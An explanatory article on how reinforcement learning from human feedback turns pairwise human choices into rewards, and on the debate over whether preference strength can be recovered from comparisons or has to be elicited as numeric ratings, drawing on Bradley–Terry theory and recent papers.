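# Preference strength and the proposed alternatives to RLHF

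## How RLHF learns from pairwise choices, and what preference strength means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, today mostly language models, using people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when a goal is hard to write as a formula but easy to recognise in an example, such as clarity or a kind tone. People judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and the AI model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

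RLHF predates today's language-model chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The team collected comparisons rather than scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

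In RLHF, the record of a comparison usually contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the person preferred, but not how much better they found it. Researchers disagree about whether this matters and, if it does, what to collect or compute instead.

### From a choice to a reward

The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. For each prompt, developers sample two answers from the model and a labeler picks one. Many labelers also rate how much better their choice is. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes the graded scales in common use, including the eight-point scale used for Anthropic's early Claude models, which ran from "A is far better" to "B is far better" with no option for a tie. Almost all developers then discard the rating and train only on which answer was preferred.

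Developers next build a reward model, which gives each answer a number. They usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

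The formula depends only on the reward gap, r_A − r_B. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person chooses A, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the log loss, which for one comparison is

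loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))).

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher by 2, the loss is 2.13. Every comparison therefore pushes the chosen answer's reward up relative to the other, strongly when the prediction is poor and very little when the chosen answer is already well ahead.

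A single comparison can't determine the gap between two answers' reward scores, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap settles at a finite size only when some choices conflict. Suppose one kind of answer wins 73 of 100 otherwise similar comparisons. Widening the gap in its favor lowers the loss on those 73 but raises it on the other 27, so the yes-or-no choices together determine a number, with the total loss lowest at a gap of about 1.

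Few datasets contain many comparisons of the same pair of answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that used the same formula. The leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 for each. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate N separate scores. The reward model instead generalises from similar answers elsewhere in the data, so the score gap it gives a particular pair is mostly inferred from other pairs.

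The size of the gap also depends on how the formula accounts for human error. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that 10% of responses were random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. If an answer wins 90% of the time, the original formula implies a gap of 2.2, while the adjusted one implies a gap of 2.8 for the same data.

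### From a reward to a trained model

In the last stage the AI model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and without a penalty the AI model tends to produce only a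 few high-reward answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the best achievable trained model. The probability π* gives each answer is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

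Lambert's derivation divides the objective by β and flips its sign, which turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That expression equals log(π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))). Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a probability distribution, π*, and changes the average only by an amount that training cannot affect. The remaining term is the KL divergence between the trained model and π*, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody can sum over all possible answers to compute Z(x), so in practice reinforcement learning approaches the solution in steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

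For any two answers Z(x) cancels. The odds of A against B in the trained model are the starting odds times exp(gap/β).

| Reward gap | Chance that a person chooses A | Factor on A's odds, β = 1 | Factor on A's odds, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 | about 3,000 |

With β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7 and a gap of 4 by about 55. Two reward models that rank answers identically but space their rewards differently will therefore produce different AI models. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that two utility functions that agree on every ranking lead to the same result when the penalty vanishes, but generally not when it is present. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that under a weak penalty even a small gap can shift a lot of probability, turning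 a minor error in the rewards into a large one in behaviour. The last column is consistent with this warning.

RLHF already uses magnitudes, even when each label records only which answer a person chose. The dispute is over where those magnitudes come from. The standard method estimates them from how often people choose one kind of answer over another, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

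Economists distinguish between ordinal and cardinal utility. Ordinal utility gives only the order of a person's preferences, so scoring three options 1, 2, 3 is equivalent to scoring them 1, 2, 100. Cardinal utility also gives the relative size of the differences between options, so those two sets of scores describe different preferences.

Preference strength matters as soon as a choice involves risk. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the mediocre result is worth 0, the catastrophe is worth −100, and the risky action succeeds 95% of the time. If the good result is worth 1, the risky action averages about −4, so the safe action is better. If the good result is worth 10, the risky action averages 4.5 and is the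 better choice. The three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone can't determine which action is better.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms behaves as if maximising the average of some cardinal utility. One axiom is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert says this theorem is the usual justification for fitting a single reward number. He adds that real labelers satisfy essentially none of its conditions, because their preferences drift during the work, change with the framing and are sometimes circular.

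Even cardinal utility has an arbitrary zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. For language models, the zero can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the gaps between those answers unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. The trained model stays the same too, because its formula multiplies every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues state both facts as lemmas. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

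The unit is a different matter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask when two reward functions express the same preferences over whole models, as opposed to single answers. They prove that this holds exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b may vary with the prompt x, but the scale a must be the same for all prompts. Their example shows why. One model beats another by 100 units of utility on a medical prompt because it avoids a dangerous error. It loses by 0.2 on each of two other prompts, where the rival has better spelling and style. Counting wins favours the rival by two to one, while adding up utility favours the safer model by 100 to 0.4. If we divide the rewards on the medical prompt alone by 1,000, the answers to every prompt keep the same order, but the total now favours the rival by 0.4 to 0.1.

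A model stores everything in one set of weights, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. A model that could improve on every prompt independently would rarely face this trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. The KL penalty also links prompts. Because every prompt shares the same β, doubling the rewards on one prompt has the same effect there as halving β, so prompts with inflated rewards pull the model further from where it began.

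### Three things that pass for strength

Writers on RLHF use "strength" for at least three quantities.

Intensity is how much better one person finds one answer than another, which is a difference in that person's utility. This is the strict meaning of "preference strength". Consistency is how regularly the same person would make the same choice if asked repeatedly. Agreement is the share of people who would make that choice.

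How consistently people choose one answer over another can easily differ from how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both pairs every time, so consistency and agreement are close to 100% in each case. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns the two improvements equal rewards, even though people's preference is much stronger in the second pair.

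When people disagree, RLHF can learn a higher reward for the option with lower average utility. Suppose seven out of ten people prefer A to B by 1 unit each on a shared scale, and the other three prefer B by 10 units each. The 70% share translates into a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of A, but average utility favours B by 2.3 units. The two measures disagree because the choices don't record how much more strongly the three people feel.

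The Bradley–Terry formula does not determine which of these quantities a reward gap measures, because different assumptions about labelers lead to the same formula. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each labeler is consistent but has different biases from the others, so the choice probability measures agreement among labelers. They note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison instead. Halpern and colleagues define the probability as the chance that a randomly drawn labeler prefers the answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes larger gaps as making the preference more reliable, and none of these interpretations includes how much anyone cares.

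Inferring preference intensity from how consistently people choose requires one more assumption. The chance of choosing A can be modeled as the logistic function of s × (u_A − u_B), where u is the person's utility and s is choice sharpness, meaning how quickly choices become near-certain as the utility gap grows. Training recovers only the product of s and the utility gap. A utility gap of 1 with s = 4 and a utility gap of 4 with s = 1 both produce a 98% choice rate and a reward gap of 4. If s is the same on every prompt, reward gaps are proportional to intensity, and the standard method obtains cardinal utility from ordinal labels. But there seems to be little reason to expect s to be constant. A labeler with no medical training can easily spot a misspelt word but may miss a wrong drug dose, in which case the more serious difference receives the smaller reward gap.

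Asking people directly how strong their preferences are does not by itself remove the ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators grade each comparison from −3 to 3, with the sign showing which response they prefer. The paper sets aside one annotator at a time, keeps only the cases where all the others prefer the same response, and checks whether the strength of their grades predicts the missing annotator's choice. The results support treating the grades as informative, but they do not establish that the steps between grades are equal, and they cannot separate a larger difference in quality from one that is larger only relative to the noise. In the notation above, the grades might track either the utility gap or the gap multiplied by s.

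When labelers disagree, their pairwise choices do not reveal the mixture of opinions that produced them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports this result and a remedy, which is to collect rankings of three or more answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who labeled what and on the loss function that combined the labels, rather than a neutral "human preference".

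### What each position would change

Some researchers would change little about RLHF. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, which it can learn from pairwise choices. Developers who have graded labels usually reduce them to chosen and rejected, which fits this view, though possibly for other reasons.

Researchers who want different data would either ask labelers about preference strength or infer it from other evidence. Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model unless it has some cardinal information. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the extra question by inferring strength from response times or agreement among annotators, assuming that quick or unanimous choices tend to reflect strong preferences.

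Labels that record how strongly a rater prefers an answer have no effect if the loss function uses only which answer was preferred, so proposals to collect richer labels usually also propose changing the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, so that the reward model would learn a wider gap for stronger preferences. In Lambert's illustration, answers with quality scores of 5 and 2 get a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead fits the reward model to the ordered grades, and several variants of DPO require a wider gap for some pairs than for others.

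A third camp objects to the aggregation rule, the way training combines the preferences of people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that favors broad acceptability over intense support. Alternatives include other voting rules and methods that treat training as a game between competing models. Theorists compare them by distortion, which measures how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case.

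The most radical proposals replace the training target, using written principles, rubrics, checks that a program can run, or goals inferred from people's behavior instead of comparisons. Some of these methods still depend on judgments of preference strength. Whoever writes a weighted rubric has to decide how many points to deduct for a missing safety warning and how many for a clumsy sentence. This is a cardinal judgment, made once by the rubric's writer instead of many times by labelers.

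## The case that pairwise choices are enough

Developers who collect only pairwise choices can accept that preference strength matters, but argue that a large set of choices already contains it and that asking people for numbers would add new errors. Some uses of a reward model also need only the order of the answers.

### Recovering magnitude from inconsistent choices

Whitfill and Slocum's proof that ordinal data can't reliably identify the most preferred model assumes that each label records without error which answer is better. Real labelers are inconsistent, and the case for pairwise data relies on this. If people reverse themselves more often when the difference between two answers is small, the rate of reversals indicates the size of the difference.

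Suppose people choose answer A over C 95% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. The odds are 19 to 1 for A against C, which gives a gap of 2.94, and 7 to 3 for B against C, which gives 0.85. A's reward is therefore about 2.1 higher than B's, and people should choose A over B about 89% of the time. This estimate requires no numerical ratings and no direct comparison of A with B.

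The prediction would fail if people chose A over B only 75% of the time, because no set of three scores would reproduce all three rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the model fits if and only if each answer can be given a number such that the odds for any pair are the ratio of their numbers. One way to guarantee this is to draw the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt independently. An answer's reward is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among preferred answers divided by its frequency among rejected ones, so an answer that is ten times as common among preferred answers gets a reward of 2.3.

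A good fit does not show that the gaps measure how much anyone cares. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can satisfy the condition by producing good answers with one generator and bad answers with another. The resulting gaps reflect the difference between the two generators, not any person's judgment of strength.

### Learning from pairs that appear only once

Whitfill and Slocum object that labelers usually compare a given pair of answers only once. The reply is that a reward model generalises from similar pairs, and Sun and colleagues prove that this can work. They represent each prompt and answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and assume that reward varies smoothly with the embedding. Under that assumption, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss converges on the true choice probabilities as comparisons accumulate, even if no pair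 is compared twice. Its reward gaps also approach the true ones across most of the embedding space.

The comparisons also have to connect all the items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies n comparisons among d items with separate scores. If nobody compares an item from one group with an item from another, the data can't determine the gap between the groups. When comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the total squared error scales as d²/n. Comparing each item only with its neighbors in a chain leaves a worst-case error that scales at least as d³/n. The analysis also assumes that the noise in each comparison is known and the same for every pair. This is another form of the constant choice sharpness assumption, and the recovered magnitudes depend on it.

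To test how well learning carries over between real datasets, Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They then tested all four models on general instruction-following comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Correct choices |
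|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 75% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, and the models trained on them did worst despite their large reward gaps. UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. These figures support the claim that reward models generalise to new pairs, but they measure only whether a model ranks two answers correctly, so a model could score well and still get the size of the gap between their rewards wrong.

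### Avoiding a shared scale

Two labelers can agree that one answer is better without agreeing on what 7 out of 10 means. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his blog on AI control, Paul Christiano explains why rating is difficult. A rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Ratings also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent enough that noise doesn't hide them. Christiano thought comparisons that record only which option was better would be fine for most of the uses he had in mind.

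In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also gave consistency as their main reason for collecting comparisons. They also ran a test without human error, in which a computer that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact scores. On simulated robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. With 700 comparisons, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

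This is good evidence that binary labels can be enough, since Christiano and colleagues note that the relative size of rewards matters on the robotics tasks. The computer never made mistakes, so the magnitudes can't have come from inconsistent choices. They probably came from comparing clips whose rewards were sums of the rewards at each moment, because comparing many different sums constrains the size of the parts. Similarly, someone who is shown many pairs of fruit baskets and told which basket in each pair is heavier can work out roughly how the weight of an apple compares with that of a plum. A reward model for language usually gives a whole answer one score, so comparisons reveal much less about magnitudes in this way.

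### When ratings beat comparisons

In principle, scores contain more information than comparisons, because a ranking can be derived from scores but not the reverse. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this advantage survives when people do the scoring. They ran seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each and randomly assigned every worker to score items or compare them. Rankings derived from scores contained more errors than direct comparisons in all seven. For distances between cities, scoring had an error rate of 46% and took the median worker 305 seconds, while comparing had an error rate of 17% and took 84 seconds. The difference in error rates was smaller on the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers, at 31% for scoring against 29% for comparing on advertising taglines, and 27% against 22% on the relevance of search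 results. These two tasks had no correct answers, so "error" meant disagreement among workers.

A comparison still provides at most one bit, so fewer errors per label do not guarantee more accurate estimates. The 2014 paper proves that the average squared error per item shrinks in proportion to d/n with either kind of label. With scores, the error is d/n times the variance of the noise in one score. In Shah and colleagues' 2015 simulations, where the noise variance was 1, comparisons gave errors of up to 9 times d/n. Comparisons can therefore recover magnitudes as well as order, but may need several times as many labels if they are as noisy as scores. The 2014 paper recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough.

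Bias changes the result more than random noise does. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that raters may distort true quality but preserve its order. In their main example, a rater squares a quality between 0 and 1, so true values of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04, and the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. If a system treats n such ratings as true quality, the loss from choosing inferior options can fall as slowly as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. If n comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model without distortion, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/√n, so 4 times as many comparisons are enough to halve it.

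The advantage disappears when comparisons have the same bias as ratings. For a choice between two options, Ji and colleagues prove that ratings then need fewer labels as long as the variance of their noise is at most 4. That limit is very high for a scale from 0 to 1, since it allows a standard deviation twice the width of the scale. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people's choices are less biased than their ratings. This is plausible, but comparisons could also have succeeded because they are quicker to collect.

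Even badly calibrated scores can contain more information than a ranking. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) consider two reviewers who are each randomly assigned one of two items to score. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than chance. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises from 50% as the gap between the scores grows.

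Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items. The lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the harsh reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1. If the harsh reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7. The gap is larger when the better item scores higher, so a rule can beat guessing by picking the higher-scored item more often as the gap grows. One version is right about 54% of the time in this example. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing however the reviewers are calibrated, as long as each reviewer's scores rise with true quality. They exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. The result matters less for RLHF, where the same labeler usually sees both answers.

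### Uses that need only the order

In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Sun and colleagues build a general argument on this fact. They call a learned reward r̂ order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two answers,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂) × (r₁ − r₂) > 0.

The two gaps must have the same sign but can differ in size. Nobody observes the true reward, so training can only aim for agreement with labelers. Sun and colleagues assume that labelers make fewer mistakes as the true difference grows. They then prove that if labelers are accurate on most pairs, a model that agrees with almost all the labels also puts almost all pairs in the true order.

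On this view, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is a harder problem than necessary, because it requires estimating choice probabilities as well as predicting winners. Sun and colleagues instead propose using an ordinary classifier to predict, from each answer separately, whether it won its comparison. The classifier's output is then used as the reward.

True magnitudes can even make the order of answers harder to learn. An error in the estimated gap between two answers changes their order only if it is larger than the true gap. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses this fact to analyze how much data training needs. Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores of 16 simulated items with evenly spaced ranks, which widened the smallest gaps. Models trained on comparisons generated from the ranks learned the order more accurately, especially when data were scarce.

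The argument is sound for best-of-N sampling, and Sun and colleagues extend it to other settings where a system can choose the best option for each prompt separately. It does not cover the usual last stage of RLHF, where the sizes of the reward gaps also affect the trained model and improving results on some prompts can worsen them on others.

Christiano's essay avoids magnitudes differently, by changing the definition of success. It treats comparisons as payoffs in a two-player game and looks for options that no alternative reliably outperforms. Adopting this standard means accepting that a majority with weak preferences beats a minority with strong ones.

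### Large gaps and the shape of the curve

Choice rates measure large differences poorly. A reward gap of 5 implies that people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 implies 99.995%. In about half of all sets of 100 comparisons, nobody would choose the worse answer at a gap of 5, so the results would look the same as for a gap of 10. Estimating a gap near 5 takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating one near 0 to the same precision, and a gap near 10 takes about 5,500 times as many. Shah and colleagues prove in the 2015 paper that the worst-case error grows without limit if qualities can be arbitrarily far apart.

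Careless mistakes make this worse. If 10% of responses are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the two choice rates become 94.4% and 95.0%. Most reversals are then careless mistakes, which are unrelated to the size of the gap.

One reply is to measure large gaps in steps. A gap of 10 can be split into five steps of 2, and at each step people choose the better answer 88% of the time, a rate that is easy to estimate. Dividing the comparisons evenly among the steps gives the same precision with about 90 times fewer comparisons than comparing the two endpoints directly. A reward model can do something similar if its training data contain answers of intermediate quality.

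Another reply is that the difference between a reward gap of 5 and a gap of 10 rarely matters within one prompt. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, training leaves the worse one with a probability of 0.7% for a gap of 5 and 0.005% for a gap of 10, so users will seldom see it in either case. The difference matters more when the worse answer is dangerous, since a million conversations would include about 6,700 bad answers in the first case and 45 in the second.

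Sun and colleagues conclude from their error bound that labelers should compare answers with similar rewards. But they also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, partly because those answers tend to differ more in quality, which leads to fewer wrong labels. In their simplest model, labelers get 67% of pairs right at one level of variance in quality and 84% at ten times that variance. Larger differences help a reward model learn which answers are better, while smaller ones help it learn by how much, so the best dataset depends on which the developer needs.

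The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in judgments of a given pair is logistic. Whitfill and Slocum object that the amounts people would pay for better answers cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and have thinner tails. This is weak evidence against the model, because their distribution pools thousands of different pairs, and the true gaps between those pairs could follow any distribution.

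Sun and colleagues note that a normal curve is an equally natural choice. It would change the prediction in the opening example only from 89% to 87%. The two curves diverge where choices are nearly unanimous. The gap behind a 99.9% choice rate is 6.3 times as large as the gap behind a 75% rate on the logistic curve, and 4.6 times as large on the normal curve. More data does not correct a wrong model. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues with about 131,000 comparisons, predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true and 6.6 points when it was false.

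Even with the right curve, how sharply labelers choose may differ between kinds of error. Intermediate answers help only if labelers notice small medical errors as reliably as small spelling errors. Otherwise the steps measure how easy each kind of error is to see, and adding them up gives a precise estimate of that visibility rather than preference strength.

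## The case for asking people for numbers

If labelers state how much better one answer is than another, developers do not have to infer the difference from the labelers' mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum make the fullest case for asking for numbers. They support it with a proof that ordinal data can't settle certain trade-offs, and with experiments on models trained on stated amounts of money.

### The two-prompt proof

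Whitfill and Slocum start from one developer's preferences over whole models, because a developer releases a single model and can't pick each answer separately. They assume four things about these preferences. The developer can compare any two models, and the comparisons never form a cycle. If the developer ranks models A, B and C in that order, B is exactly as good as some mixture of A and C, meaning a model that answers like A with a fixed probability and like C otherwise. Finally, if the developer prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C with the same share of C.

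From these assumptions they derive a number r(x, y) for every answer y to every prompt x. The developer always prefers the model with the higher total of

π(y | x) × r(x, y), summed over all prompts and answers,

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The derivation treats a model as a bet and the prompts as the events that decide what it pays, which lets Whitfill and Slocum use a theorem from the economics of uncertainty. The same preferences also settle which of two answers to a prompt is better: the better answer improves any model in which it replaces the other. Ordinal data list these verdicts without error.

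Suppose a developer can choose between only two models, which differ on just two prompts. Model A gives sound advice on a medical prompt where Model B makes a dangerous error, and Model B has better spelling and style on the other prompt. One developer values the medical correction at 100 and the better style at 0.2. Another, who is building a proofreading tool for fiction, values them at 0.1 and 0.2. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their ordinal data are identical. An algorithm given the same data and models returns the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they value less.

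More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the two developers would agree on all of them. If a third model had both improvements, both developers would want it, and ordinal data would be enough to find it. The theorem therefore matters only to the extent that training forces a model to give up one improvement for another. Whitfill and Slocum's evidence of such tradeoffs is the DPO run in which 27 of 100 tracked comparisons got worse. That is one run, and some of the 27 may have worsened because of ordinary fluctuation in training rather than a real conflict between prompts.

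### How much a developer can lose

The two-prompt proof shows that an algorithm can return the worse model, but not how much worse it can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the loss in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that a pretrained model already contains a set of strategies for answering, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for each prompt. The model can't match every prompt to its ideal strategy, so many prompts have to share a strategy. Zhao and colleagues then treat the prompts as voters and the strategies as candidates.

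The numbers below fit one of their examples, in which all prompts must share one strategy. The Borda count gives a strategy 2 points for each prompt where it comes first and 1 point for each where it comes second.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

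Strategy C has the highest total but never gives the best answer. RLHF, which follows the Borda count under ideal conditions, picks A.

Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning often resembles strategy C. A model that goes back to check its work gets more problems right overall, but on an easy problem the checking only makes the answer longer. They found two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeler, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. That is sensible when both answers are right. The harm comes on other problems, where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer but a comparison showing this would have counted no more than any other.

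The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every training algorithm, given unlimited error-free comparisons. Distortion is the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that training delivers. For any model and algorithm, there are utilities for which distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, so quadrupling the strategies doubles this lower bound. This is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate the loss on ordinary tasks. The problem can arise even without disagreement between people, when a single labeler with consistent views provides all the comparisons.

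### What labelers' mistakes can reveal

Both proofs assume that the preference alone determines every label, which rules out the inconsistent choices that the Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate strength. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyze how much this matters for an agent that earns reward step by step. In some environments, error-free comparisons of the agent's behavior do not determine the sizes of the rewards. But if people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, with a known choice sharpness and unlimited data, comparisons of short stretches of behavior determine the reward of every possible step. Imperfect labels can therefore contain more information than perfect ones, though Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends very heavily on the precise form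 of the mistakes.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) makes the same kind of assumption, that choice probabilities depend on an underlying reward, and proves that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can then learn from comparisons with little or no loss of efficiency. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem excludes such labels. Whitfill and Slocum therefore have to rely on their separate objections to Bradley–Terry, which concern near-unanimous choices and pairs that labelers compare only once.

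Zhao and colleagues add a case in which people's mistakes are informative but don't reveal enough. Suppose the chance of choosing an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two answers' utilities. People then choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time, and one worth 0.02 over one worth 0.01 just as often. Multiplying every utility on a prompt by 50 doesn't change the choice rates, so we can't tell from the choices which prompt matters more. The worst loss here grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

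This rule is also a Bradley–Terry model. It uses the utilities directly where the standard version uses their exponentials, and any set of choice rates that fits one version fits the other. A developer can't determine from comparisons alone which version is true. Using the standard formula therefore means making an assumption about people that would need other evidence, such as stated amounts or choices involving risk.

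### Yes-or-no questions that cross prompts

The impossibility theorem covers comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A labeler could instead choose which of two improvements matters more, the corrected medical advice on one prompt or the better style on the other. That choice requires no numbers, and it distinguishes the two developers in the proof. Same-prompt comparisons don't show how improvements on different prompts compare. Numbers are one way to supply this information, and an efficient one, because a single number places an improvement on a common scale with all the others, whereas 25,000 improvements could be paired in more than 300 million ways.

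In the cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues recommend, labelers instead judge whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Preferences over models do not determine this judgment, since the zero point of utility can differ from prompt to prompt. But if a labeler judges all answers on one scale, the comparisons can still reveal something about the strength of their preferences. For example, if a labeler ranks sound medical advice first, followed by polished style, clumsy style and dangerous medical advice, then the gap between the two medical answers must be larger than the gap between the two styles, because both styles fall between the medical answers.

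Zhao and colleagues suggest asking labelers to call a tie unless one answer is significantly better, so the remaining labels would concern only large differences. They expect this to work for a narrow set of tasks, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails.

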